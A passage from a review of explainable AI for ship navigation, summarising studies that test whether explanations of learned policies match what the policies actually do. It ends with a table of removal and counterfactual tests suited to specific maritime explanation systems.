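Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a test on this principle, with a language model in place of human participants. They trained three policies for an open-world game, using rewards that led one to seek diamonds, another to hoard items and the third to avoid attacking monsters. For each of 41 scenarios, the language model read an explanation, proposed five changes to the situation and predicted the policy's action after each. The researchers then ran the policy to check the predictions.

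When language models wrote the explanations without checking them against the policy, only 14 to 18 per cent of the predictions were correct, although the explanations scored about 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. When a program tested each claim by editing the situation and running the policy, the share of correct predictions rose to 46 per cent. Asking the model to revise its draft without those tests left the share at 18 per cent.

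Kim and colleagues' results support checking a narrator's sentences against the policy, but more than half the predictions still failed. The checked version also processed about 2.6 times as much text as the same system without checks, which could be too slow for an officer with a minute to decide. The score favours explanations that make a few simple claims, since these are easier to test. They did not test whether people would predict better.

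The researchers also found a counterpart to the textbook problem. On three familiar data sets, a language model with no access to the classifier's workings scored 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. It could rely on general knowledge about subjects such as diabetes and credit. When they removed the most important input and retrained the classifier, the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text.

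Tests with people can also fail to measure whether an explanation matches the policy. In the SILVER study, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning saw a game situation and a decision tree, and had to work out the tree's action. This tested their ability to read the tree but not to predict the policy it imitated.

An explanation of what the policy does at one moment may also not be enough to predict what it will do next. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) argue in *From Explainability to Interpretability* that Shapley values for single situations have this limitation because they give no overall picture of the policy. In Shefin and colleagues' nine-condition user study, explanations of an agent's whole strategy gave participants clearer insight than explanations of single decisions. Officers may need both kinds, since they have to judge the present turn and anticipate later ones.

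A correct prediction does not prove that the stated reason was true. Officers could learn from a plot that own ship usually turns away from the brightest ship, even if something else causes both the colour and the turn. The researcher would need to include encounters in which own ship does not turn away from the brightest ship. A removal test finds such encounters.

### Which test suits which ship explanation

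The table applies these tests to explanations for ships. "Untested" means the preprint on the Osaka system reports no such test. "Not checked" means someone may or may not have published one.

| Explanation and system | Claim | Network or rule behind it | Test that would expose a false claim | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger score, learned policy (Yoshioka and Hashimoto) | This ship will cost own ship reward | Critic | Simulate the voyage with and without her and compare the reward | Untested |
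| Intention index, learned policy (Yoshioka and Hashimoto) | Own ship is steering for this ship | Actor and critic | Remove her from the actor's input, alone and with other ships | Untested |
| Attributions, learned docking policy (Gjærum and colleagues) | This input determined the thruster command | Surrogate tree | Change the input and run the policy; compare tree and policy in rare situations | Average match published, these tests not checked |
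| Counterfactual, learned docking policy (Gjærum and colleagues) | The command would differ in this situation | Policy network, with a tree to find the situation | Check that the situation is physically possible, then run the policy | Not checked |
| Rule message, learned policy with action mask (Krasowski and Althoff) | The rule changed the manoeuvre | Mask's rule program | Run the network at that moment without the mask | Not checked |
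| One-sentence reason, conventional planner (Jose and colleagues) | This cost decided the choice | Planner's costs | Leave out the cost and choose again | Not checked |
| List of facts, rule-based adviser (El-Mihoub and colleagues) | These facts led to the advice | Hand-written rules | Change one fact and run the rules again | Not checked |
| Written reason, language model that chooses the action (Agyei and colleagues) | The risk score was a main reason | Language model | Remove the risk score and ask again | Partly: removing one of its inputs changed few decisions |

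The intention index would be among the easiest explanations to test. Yoshioka and Hashimoto concluded from it that a ship on own ship's port quarter had no influence on the decision. Deleting that ship from the saved observations and rerunning the actor would show whether they were right.

The same program could run on board. At each step, it could remove the highlighted ship, first alone and then together with each other ship in turn. If none of these removals changed the rudder order, the display could drop the highlight before an officer relied on it.
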